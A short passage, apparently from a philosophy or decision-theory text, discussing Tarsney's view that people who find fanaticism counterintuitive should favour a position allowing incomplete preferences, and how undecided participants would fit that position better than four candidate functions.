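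Some people will have no answer to several of these questions. Tarsney thinks that those who find fanaticism counterintuitive should prefer a position that is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical and permits incomplete preferences. If most participants still couldn't choose after having time to think, that position would describe them better than any of the four functions.
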